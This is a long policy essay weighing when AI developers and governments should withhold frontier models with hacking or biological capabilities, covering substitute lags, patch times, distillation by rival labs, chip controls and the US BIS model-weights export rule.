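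Organisations that fix their own code can move much faster. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. Defenders with enough staff can evidently fix many flaws without a restricted model. A developer that wants its restriction to give defenders useful time to prepare may need to pay people to check and fix flaws, as well as provide access to the model.

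### How long defences take

In the same May update, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By then they had fixed only 75 of 530 such flaws, so the average left out most of the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Installing a fix can take longer than writing it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often test a fix first to avoid crashes and must take systems offline to install many fixes. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that Verizon found a median time to patch a flaw fully of 43 days in its latest data, up from 32 the year before. The organisations Verizon studied had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

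Writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, a total of 57 days. A four-month lag would leave about two months to find and check the flaws, which is tight but feasible for a well-run company and too short for the slowest organisations. Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied data to Verizon, estimates in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that about 9 per cent of cases have no near-term prospect of a fix. These cases matter because, as Axios notes, most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not patched.

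There don't seem to be comparable statistics for biological defences, but some clearly take much longer than a few months. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome, and Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than any before them. A government could stockpile masks sooner. It might also be able to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, if it had the rules ready. A delay of one lag therefore allows less useful preparation in biology than in cybersecurity, unless the government starts before the dangerous model exists.

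### Why leaders reach a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is time to prepare at all. A developer spends i dollars on computing power for training. The function f_h gives the number of calculations that money buys, and f_a gives the performance those calculations produce:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

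As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys a better model than before (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and they usually have something stronger by the time others can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious users a critical period. They suggest that leaders use their better models to build defences against weaker ones, for example by finding flaws before attackers do.

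They also point out limits to this argument. If performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders stop improving while everyone else catches up. Some fields may favour attackers so heavily that a better model doesn't help defenders enough. For example, even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a slightly worse model.

A bigger difficulty is that the basic argument assumes people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that publishing weights lets others skip the cost of training, and strong capabilities now normally spread this way. The length of the critical period therefore depends less on how quickly training gets cheaper than on when a few well-funded labs decide to publish their weights, which is harder to predict.

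### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between targeting the frontier, wherever it is at the time, and targeting a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Preventing biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure calls for a fixed target. But reaching a fixed level gets cheaper every year, so keeping it from terrorists indefinitely would take increasingly intrusive controls. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with enough soil.

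Toner therefore recommends treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society can build defences against a danger it knows is coming. Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start sooner. Forecasting deserves more attention than it gets, since it takes nothing away from ordinary users and may be the only way to gain enough time for biological defences.

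The buffer may be too short. Toner described the lag as "months or years", and recent estimates range from about three to eight months, but open-source maintainers have years of work waiting. Toner accepts that fast progress could bring several threats at once, or a new technique could suddenly make published models much better at hacking.

Supporters of stricter controls could argue that if vaccines take years, the restriction should last for years. But *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that limiting the spread of capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also holds back beneficial uses. Neither side has a good answer when defences against a danger take longer to build than any restriction can last.

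Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, questioned the value of delay in early autumn, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities, had been public for over a month with little public evidence of serious damage. After a run of critical vulnerabilities in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies manage software.

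Lambert is right that breaking into a system takes more than finding a flaw, so a jump in test scores can exaggerate the rise in successful attacks. But the calm after GLM-5.3's release is poor evidence about what would have happened in April, because defenders had had almost five months with Mythos by the time GLM-5.3 came out. We would expect little damage if the capability was less dangerous than people feared, but also if the head start worked.

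Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If that is true, the difference in success rates was small and the restriction achieved little. But attackers also need to build attacks that exploit those flaws, and Mythos has done much better than open-weight rivals on tests of that skill.

### Restricting one model or every new model

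Restricting a single model delays open access to its capabilities once, until a substitute appears. A standing policy of restricting every new frontier model until it has a substitute repeats that delay at each level of capability. In a hypothetical example, a better frontier model arrives every four months, just as an open-weight equivalent of the previous one appears, and each new model raises the success rate of attacks by one percentage point.

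| Best model open to everyone | No restriction | Only the first model restricted | Every new model restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 4 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Months 4 to 8 | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Months 8 to 12 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Expected harms in the year | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The last row keeps the earlier assumptions that there are 20 attempts a year and that 75 per cent of them are stopped. Restricting one model avoids 0.05 harms, and restricting all three avoids 0.15. The standing policy would keep avoiding 0.15 harms a year for as long as it remained in place and the gap stayed the same.

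Even so, the danger rises under the standing policy, and only better defences can bring it down. In the final four months attackers can use a 4 per cent model, which is more dangerous than the 3 per cent model they would have had at the start with no restriction. In Toner's terms, the policy can work as a frontier target but not as a fixed one, because it keeps any particular capability away for at most four months.

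A standing policy gives defenders a new head start at each level. But if they need six months to deal with one model's findings and the next model arrives after four, they fall further behind each time. The backlog in open-source software suggests this is already happening to some defenders.

AI companies have tried both temporary and standing restrictions. Z.ai planned to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, about as long as maintainers took to fix a serious flaw but less than half of Verizon's median time for patching one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its access programmes for defenders into three tiers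 in October. Widening access over time is sensible in a standing policy, because preparation depends on how many defenders can take part.

### What the restriction costs

Lost defence most directly offsets the benefit of a delay. In the hospital example, attackers with the frontier model would cause 0.2 shutdowns in four months. If open access would have let excluded hospitals and security firms prevent a quarter of those, the restriction blocks defenders from preventing 0.05 shutdowns, exactly as many as it prevents by slowing attackers. Vetted access reduces this loss but does not remove it, since small organisations are less likely to apply and firms in some countries may not be eligible. Mosk warns that restricted release leaves firms in different countries with unequal security.

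Other losses are harder to see. Bengio and colleagues point out that general-purpose models already have uses in healthcare and scientific research. If withholding a model delayed by four months a treatment that would save 300 people a year, 100 people who might have lived would die. Nobody could identify them, so a developer could easily leave them out of its calculation.

Substitutes reduce the harm a restriction does to legitimate users as well as its benefits. If an open-weight model is nearly as good as the restricted one, many legitimate users, like attackers, can switch to it and lose only the difference in quality. Critics who call a restriction both futile and very harmful need to explain why law-abiding users can't switch as easily as attackers. Sometimes they have a good explanation, for instance when a hospital's rules forbid Chinese models or its staff can't run a large model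 securely.

Concentrated power is the hardest harm to quantify. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe frontier labs as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than governments can design rules (*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*). When a lab chooses who may use its best model, it also chooses whose software gets safer first. A few months of that may be tolerable, but a standing policy would give the same small group better tools than everyone else for years. If governments tried to enforce such a policy worldwide, the harm could be far greater. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that makes enforcement easier.

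### The break-even condition

To compare costs and benefits, a decision-maker has to put both in the same unit. Let H be the cost of one harm in dollars, A the attempts per year, L the lag in years, d the difference in success rates, s the share stopped and P the harms avoided through preparation. Let c be the yearly cost of the restriction and F any one-off cost, such as setting up a vetting system. The restriction is worthwhile if

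H × (A × L × d × s + P) > c × L + F

Without preparation or one-off costs, L appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

H × A × d × s > c

In that case the lag changes the size of a restriction's total gain or loss, but not whether the restriction is worthwhile. If we assume, for illustration, that each hospital shutdown costs $1 billion, the restriction in the starting case is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $150 million a year. With the substitute at 2.9 per cent, that limit falls to $15 million.

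One-off costs make very short restrictions a bad idea. Suppose the restriction costs $20 million to set up and $60 million a year to run. If it lasts four months, it costs $40 million and brings $50 million in benefits, but if it lasts two months, it costs $30 million and brings only $25 million. It breaks even at about 2.7 months, which is slightly less than Raschka's general estimate of the lag.

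If preparation avoids the full 0.4 shutdowns, the four-month benefit rises from $50 million to $450 million. Preparation can therefore justify a restriction that could not be justified by its direct effect alone. This gives a developer that wants to withhold a model an incentive to be optimistic about how much preparation will achieve. The developer could guard against this by publishing how many defenders have access and how many fixes they have installed.

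For a catastrophe, the condition is easy to meet in a calculation but almost impossible to check. Suppose a biological attack would cost $1 trillion, someone seriously attempts one every ten years, and the restriction again stops 75 per cent of attempts and costs $60 million a year. The restriction breaks even if the frontier model raises the success rate by 0.08 percentage points more than the substitute does. No feasible trial could detect a difference that small, so a developer could use this arithmetic to justify restricting almost any model that knows some biology. A critic could justify releasing the same model by making equally large guesses about the cures it might help find. When the stakes are this high, the result depends mostly on the guesses used, so a developer should show how much it changes under other plausible ones.

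## How restrictions change the substitutes

A restriction can change how soon a substitute arrives, although the calculations so far treat that lag as known before the developer decides. Rivals who train on a frontier model's answers lose a source of data when they lose access, which lengthens the lag. Customers who lose access may spend their money on open-weight models instead, which could shorten it. Governments also affect the lag when they limit chips or decide what companies may publish.

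Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, the gap in scores on Epoch's index narrowed from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 that November.

A restriction can also change the measured lag without affecting rivals. Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears 200 days after a lab finishes training a model. The lag from public release is 170 days if the lab released its model 30 days after training, but only 86 days if it waited 114 days. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. A short lag after long testing is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers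 have sped up.

Published estimates of the lag also come from a period when rivals could use most frontier models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. Judging a restriction similarly requires estimating how large the gap would be if a model were withheld, which depends heavily on distillation.

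### What rivals learn from a frontier model

In distillation, a developer can target a particular skill by choosing which prompts to send to a stronger model, and its own model often learns to imitate the worked steps as well as the final answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another American think tank, describes how developers can also use the stronger model to remove errors from training data and to grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems.

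After imitation, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the biggest gains now come from this stage, where another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek showed with an early reasoning model that a lab can skip imitation, although this makes training less efficient. Chinese labs could also pay experts to write examples, as American labs do, but copying is cheaper.

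The essay is convincing about problems that a computer can check, such as sums, but less so about tasks like converting a large program to another language, where judging the result takes a capable model. A lab that loses access to the best model for grading may have more trouble with such tasks.

In experiments, the gains from distillation vary widely between tasks. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a very small open-weight model on worked solutions from three American models. On school-level word problems, the small model scored 52 to 55 per cent, compared with 3 per cent when it learned only from questions and final answers. On harder mathematics, it scored 12 to 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent. A small model that starts near zero has much more to gain from a teacher model than Kimi K3.1 Pro does, so we can't infer from these figures how much distillation shortens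 the lag at the frontier.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing needed to reach similar broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, combined. If distillation reduced the computing needed by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times.

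Few dispute that Chinese labs use American models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimates that the exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training. He still doubts that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is a crucial factor for Chinese models.

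The volumes don't closely match the ranking of open-weight models. Alibaba and MiniMax account for most of the exchanges, but neither made any of the five leading models in Artificial Analysis's comparison. DeepSeek made the second-best model but accounts for only 150,000 exchanges, a number Lambert considers negligible. This is only suggestive, because Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, Alibaba may be keeping more of its best models closed, and Chinese labs can distil from one another.

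People close to the matter also disagree about why the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* gives another explanation, that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and other Chinese labs develop it further.

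CNAS argues that competitive companies would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth its cost to them, but the cost is low, so it could be worthwhile even if it saved only a few weeks. A proper test would require training the same large model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the necessary data.

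### Two recent cases

Mythos provides a rough test of whether withholding a model slows its rivals. Chinese labs could not simply buy access to Mythos Preview in April, but GLM-5.3 approached its exploit-building ability four to five months later. That lag is within the usual range for cyber skills, so the restriction doesn't seem to have lengthened it much. However, GPT-5.5 was on sale for most of that time, and Fable 5 was available from July. When one developer withholds a model, rivals can still learn from another company's through distillation, so the substitute problem applies there too.

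In November there were signs that rivals had begun to slow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because American defences against distillation had improved. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one anonymous source and models are often late. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and says it performs like models about three or four times its size.

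Even if the source is right, the delay came from defences such as blocking fraudulent accounts, which leave the model available to ordinary customers. A developer who wants to slow its rivals should therefore try those defences before withholding a model from everyone. Filters withhold only some of a model's answers. If Fable refuses to write exploits, a rival can't copy exploits from it directly, but it can still copy Fable's ordinary code, which may help the rival's own model learn to hack.

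Suppose an open-weight lab would need four months to match a model with access to the model's answers, and six months without it. In the hospital example, withholding the model would avoid 0.075 shutdowns instead of 0.05. A developer should claim the larger figure only if it can show that the lab had no other good model to learn from.

### Where the customers go

A restriction might also help rivals by sending them customers. Open-weight models did gain users in the summer of 2026, when they took the top five places on OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models.

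It is hard to know how much of this growth came from the June order. The order lasted only 19 days, and the releases of GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July gave customers other reasons to switch. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says Chinese models win customers largely on price. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, estimates that they offer 90 per cent of an American model's capabilities for less money.

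The usage figures also have faults. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter is a misleading sample because most people who use Claude don't use it through OpenRouter. The Fireworks comparison is between March and August in a fast-growing market, so market growth could explain some of the difference. Better evidence would come from a study that tracked the companies that used Fable before 12 June. It would count how many had moved to an open-weight model by the end of the month and how many of those returned after 1 July, but no such study seems to exist.

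Share prices are a poor substitute for that study because they reflect what investors expect and can reverse within weeks. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, AI shares fell sharply but soon recovered. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described Kimi K3 in July as the latest Chinese model to shake financial markets. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of much of the programming that customers pay Anthropic for, which is a better reason to expect a lasting shift. But Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, so the growth of open-weight models hasn't stopped customers from buying closed ones.

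Usage also funds better models only if some of the revenue reaches the labs that train them. Anyone with servers can host a published model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If an American host earns $10 million from running a Chinese model, the lab that made it may get little or nothing, depending on the licence. The lab still gains attention, which helps it attract investors and staff.

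The claim that restricting a product leads to more funding for its substitutes is therefore plausible but unproven, as it was for satellites. A single restriction of a few weeks probably has little effect. Repeated restrictions without warning could have a larger one, because a company that fears losing access to its main model has good reason to keep an open-weight model ready.

### Who gets to publish

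The lag also depends on which developers publish their weights. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber capabilities of new models before release, but did not plan to make the text public. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, insiders said the framework covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, and leaves out open-weight ones.

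If those reports are accurate, the framework can delay a closed model while an equally capable open-weight one comes out on time. It also gives an American lab a small reason to publish weights, since doing so avoids the review. There is no public evidence that any lab has done this, and a voluntary review may be too light a burden to change many labs' plans.

Tech Brew suggests two reasons for the exclusion: the government wants more American open-weight models, and a safety review would be fairly ineffective when anyone can remove the safeguards. The second reason is weak, since reviewers could test what a model can do without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a review would be more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can correct a mistake after the weights are released.

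The Chinese government has not settled how openly its companies should release AI models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech President Xi Jinping called for the country to encourage open source but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights and has so far judged the risk acceptable. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is more likely to change that judgment than fear of dissidents, whom the state already monitors closely. Mark Witzke, a researcher whom Shen (2026) quotes in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, expects that China may find its strongest models too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

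China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 don't go that far. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, which resembles the American available-in-fact test. Exports of open-source technology would also get simplified licensing. Because of the exemption, the draft wouldn't restrict Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. Depending on how officials apply the licensing rules, though, they might be able to stop a future model before publication.

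Some developers have become more cautious without being ordered to, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Baidu moved the other way, giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, and Meta has wavered for years. If Chinese labs keep their best models closed, open models could fall further behind closed ones even while Chinese labs keep pace with American ones. That would delay criminals who want a model without safeguards, but not the Chinese government.

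### Limits on chips

Limits on computing power probably affect the lag more than anything a single developer does. An American licensing rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be as long as nine months.

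Slower releases lengthen the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a lab's new model is always three months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. With six months between releases, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next model arrives, and averages six. With a year between releases, it grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. Another lab's release could reduce the lag in the meantime, but the leading open-weight model is currently well ahead of the next best.

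Chip limits can also increase the supply of substitutes. A lab that doesn't have enough chips to both serve its customers and train its next model can publish the weights and let other companies run the model for users, which Webster gives as one reason Chinese labs release openly. Chan told a House committee in April that distillation is another way for Chinese labs to cope with limited computing power. Tighter limits may therefore lead to fewer Chinese models but give labs more reason to publish each one and to copy American models.

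The net effect is probably a longer lag, since a lab can't publish a model it didn't have the resources to train. But Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which may never happen because Chinese labs could still smuggle chips, rent them elsewhere, or eventually buy enough Chinese-made ones.

### Rival policy conclusions

Those who want fewer restrictions argue that limits on American models drive customers to Chinese ones. But if most of those who switch do so because Chinese models are cheaper, lifting a restriction won't bring them back. The argument is stronger against sudden orders like the one in June, which make American models seem unreliable, than against a filter that most customers never notice.

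Others want more American open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting leading labs from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues for letting Western developers of open models distil lawfully from frontier models. Such models would help hospitals and companies that can't use Chinese ones. But an American model with downloadable weights is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one, and a stronger one would shorten the lag. The Manhattan Institute's schedule would add little risk if each release waited until people could already download a model equally capable of causing the harms of most concern.

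The supply of American models is also uncertain. Amazon released Ergo in December, but in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), Lambert calls the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models.

Supporters of limits on Chinese models mostly want to stop distillation or make it expensive. A White House memo in April accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter the practice. Enforcement will be hard, because a lab can spread its requests over several companies' services so that each company sees only some of them. Cloud providers have also promised not to share customers' prompts with the companies that made the models. Lambert thinks blocking distillation completely is almost impossible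 and that restricting chips would have far more effect.

Even partial enforcement could be worthwhile, because it may delay the next substitute without taking a model away from ordinary users. Limits on hosting or using Chinese models are harder to justify, because they would not stop foreign criminals but would hurt the American companies that build on those models.

Some people think the United States could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities on its own. mtslive's *America First* argues that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing the public release of those models would also slow Chinese labs, without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much each foreign model depends on American ones. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about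 nine times China's AI computing power. That advantage may protect the American lead, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model that is behind the frontier but still dangerous.

An agreement between governments deals with publication directly. Export law already requires a President who keeps a control despite a foreign substitute to negotiate with the countries that supply it. A first attempt to discuss distillation, at meetings in Chengdu in July, went badly. American officials complained about the practice, and Chinese officials called it a standard technique. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

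China and the United States may do better to start with cyberattacks than with distillation, which China gains from and the United States wants stopped. They have more in common on cyberattacks, because a criminal can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones, and both countries rely on much of the same software. They could agree that a lab whose model passes a set test of hacking ability will warn software makers and hold back the weights for a fixed period. Two months would match typical patching times better than the two weeks Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3.

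Each government could check the other's compliance by testing models as they were published. But a breach would be irreversible by then, so the agreement would also need some testing before release, which both governments may resist.

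## Choosing a restriction and ending it

The right restriction depends mainly on what the users of concern can already get. For a given harm and type of user, a comparison of the new model with the best substitute will usually fit one of four cases.

| Best substitute for the harmful task | Hosted model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None of any use | Keep it from the public, but give vetted defenders access | Keep private |
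| Weaker than the model | Release it with filters on the dangerous skill, and give vetted users full access | Keep private |
| Equal for some users only | Keep the filters on the public app, but drop slow vetting for professional users | Keep private, unless the users without a substitute couldn't run the model anyway |
| Equal for everyone of concern | Remove the restriction, but keep monitoring | Publish, if the other serious harms also have equal substitutes |

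When no useful substitute exists, a restriction can deny attackers most of the help the model would give them, so it may be justified for a few months even if it has serious drawbacks. Anthropic believed it was in roughly this position with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The usual mistake is to treat keeping the model private as enough, when it only delays the danger unless defenders use the time to prepare.

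When the available substitute is weaker than the restricted model, the restriction can prevent only the additional harm that the stronger model would make possible, so it should be narrow, such as a filter on requests for working exploits. People often mistakenly measure the difference between the two models on a general benchmark instead of on the harmful task.

Where a substitute serves skilled criminals but not beginners, filters on the public app are still useful against beginners. Making every security firm wait weeks for approval does much less good, because skilled criminals can use the substitute. A common error is to treat the two groups as one, which may lead an official to lift filters that still work or keep a vetting scheme that has stopped working.

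When available substitutes are fully as capable as the restricted model, the restriction burdens law-abiding users and prevents almost no harm. Monitoring is still worth keeping because it takes few resources and shows the developer what attackers are trying to do. Restrictions tend to stay in place after they stop being useful because nobody is responsible for ending them. A developer can also lift too many restrictions at once. For example, the availability of a good open-weight hacking model is no reason to lift filters on questions about pathogens.

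A licence requirement for foreigners, like the one the Commerce Department imposed in June 2026, doesn't fit any of these cases well, because criminals and novices also live in the country that issues the licence. The requirement makes most sense when the worry is a foreign government, no foreign lab has an equal model, and the developer can check who its users are.

### Tying a restriction to the best open model

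A regulator can avoid deciding case by case by writing the comparison into the restriction, so that the threshold rises whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote such a rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which mostly concerned chips but also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List.

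Under this entry, a company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 partner countries or territories. Companies based in those places or in the United States could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of Macau and a group of countries that includes China.

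The rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or an API, and it let companies from the United States and the partner countries employ foreigners to work with the weights. In both respects it was much less restrictive than the June 2026 order, which covered use of the hosted models and even Anthropic's own foreign staff.

BIS gave a simple way to count operations. For each piece of training data, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to work out how to adjust its weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would take

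6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

operations, which is just under the line. Another two trillion tokens would put it over.

BIS chose 10^26 because foreign sources already offered models below that level, so controlling them would be ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

Three exemptions tied the control to open-weight models:

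- Published weights needed no licence. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being.
- A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on a set of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if they could download a stronger one.
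- A model built by training an open-weight one further was exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number in the previous exemption, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.

The exemption for closed models had no effect at first because every known open-weight model was below 10^26 operations, but it would have mattered once a stronger one appeared. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, although it used twice the original threshold. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as letting the threshold "float upwards". BIS specified that the threshold should not fall as training became more efficient.

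The limit for derived models would also rise, to 7.5 × 10^25. A company could then take the best open-weight model, add 7 × 10^25 operations of its own training, keep the result private and export the weights freely. That model might be better than anything people could download, so the exemption would no longer depend on a substitute being available. A company could also have raised the threshold for its own closed models by publishing a strong open-weight model, because it didn't matter who published it.

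BIS handled distillation more carefully. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a huge closed one would therefore have a huge operation count, provided the developer honestly reported where its data came from.

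### Why training computation is a poor stand-in for danger

BIS called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available. The measure has advantages, since a developer can estimate it before training begins and can't lower it by teaching the model to do badly on a test.

The amount of computation used in training is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. BIS noted that private methods let closed developers get more ability from the same computing power. The data also matters. BIS warned that a model trained on biological sequences or chemical compounds could help non-experts make weapons, yet its rule would not have covered such a model below 10^26 operations, while a much larger model would have needed a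 licence even if its developer had filtered out the dangerous biology. The count also leaves out what happens after training, when a user can give a model good tools and let it try a problem hundreds of times.

The comparison with open-weight models used general benchmarks, which was a related weakness. A closed model might be behind the best open-weight model overall but ahead of it in virology, and someone planning a biological attack would then have good reason to steal it. The older rule on less capable items, § 768.10, avoids this problem by comparing items on the attributes that justified the control.

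Training computation is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to restrict. Officials could test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, then use the results to decide which ones to restrict. They would need another criterion for choosing which small, specialised models to test.

### A rule that ended only on paper that nobody filed

The controls on weights never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Formal rescission is a separate step. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, apparently to rescind and replace parts of the framework, but withdrew it about two weeks later,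 according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The old text stayed in the regulations. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part of the government's online edition, still mentioned 4E091 on 7 August 2026. Yet AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to look into the matter. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Congress could review.

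As of last summer, a company that sent such weights abroad was relying on officials to keep ignoring a regulation that they could in principle start enforcing again. An agency that wants to end a restriction should repeal it, because a press release doesn't give companies enough certainty to plan.

### When a rival releases first

Companies have their own versions of the substitute argument, the most explicit being OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version). It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition is very easy to meet when the other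 model is open-weight, since almost any filter is stronger than safeguards that users can remove.

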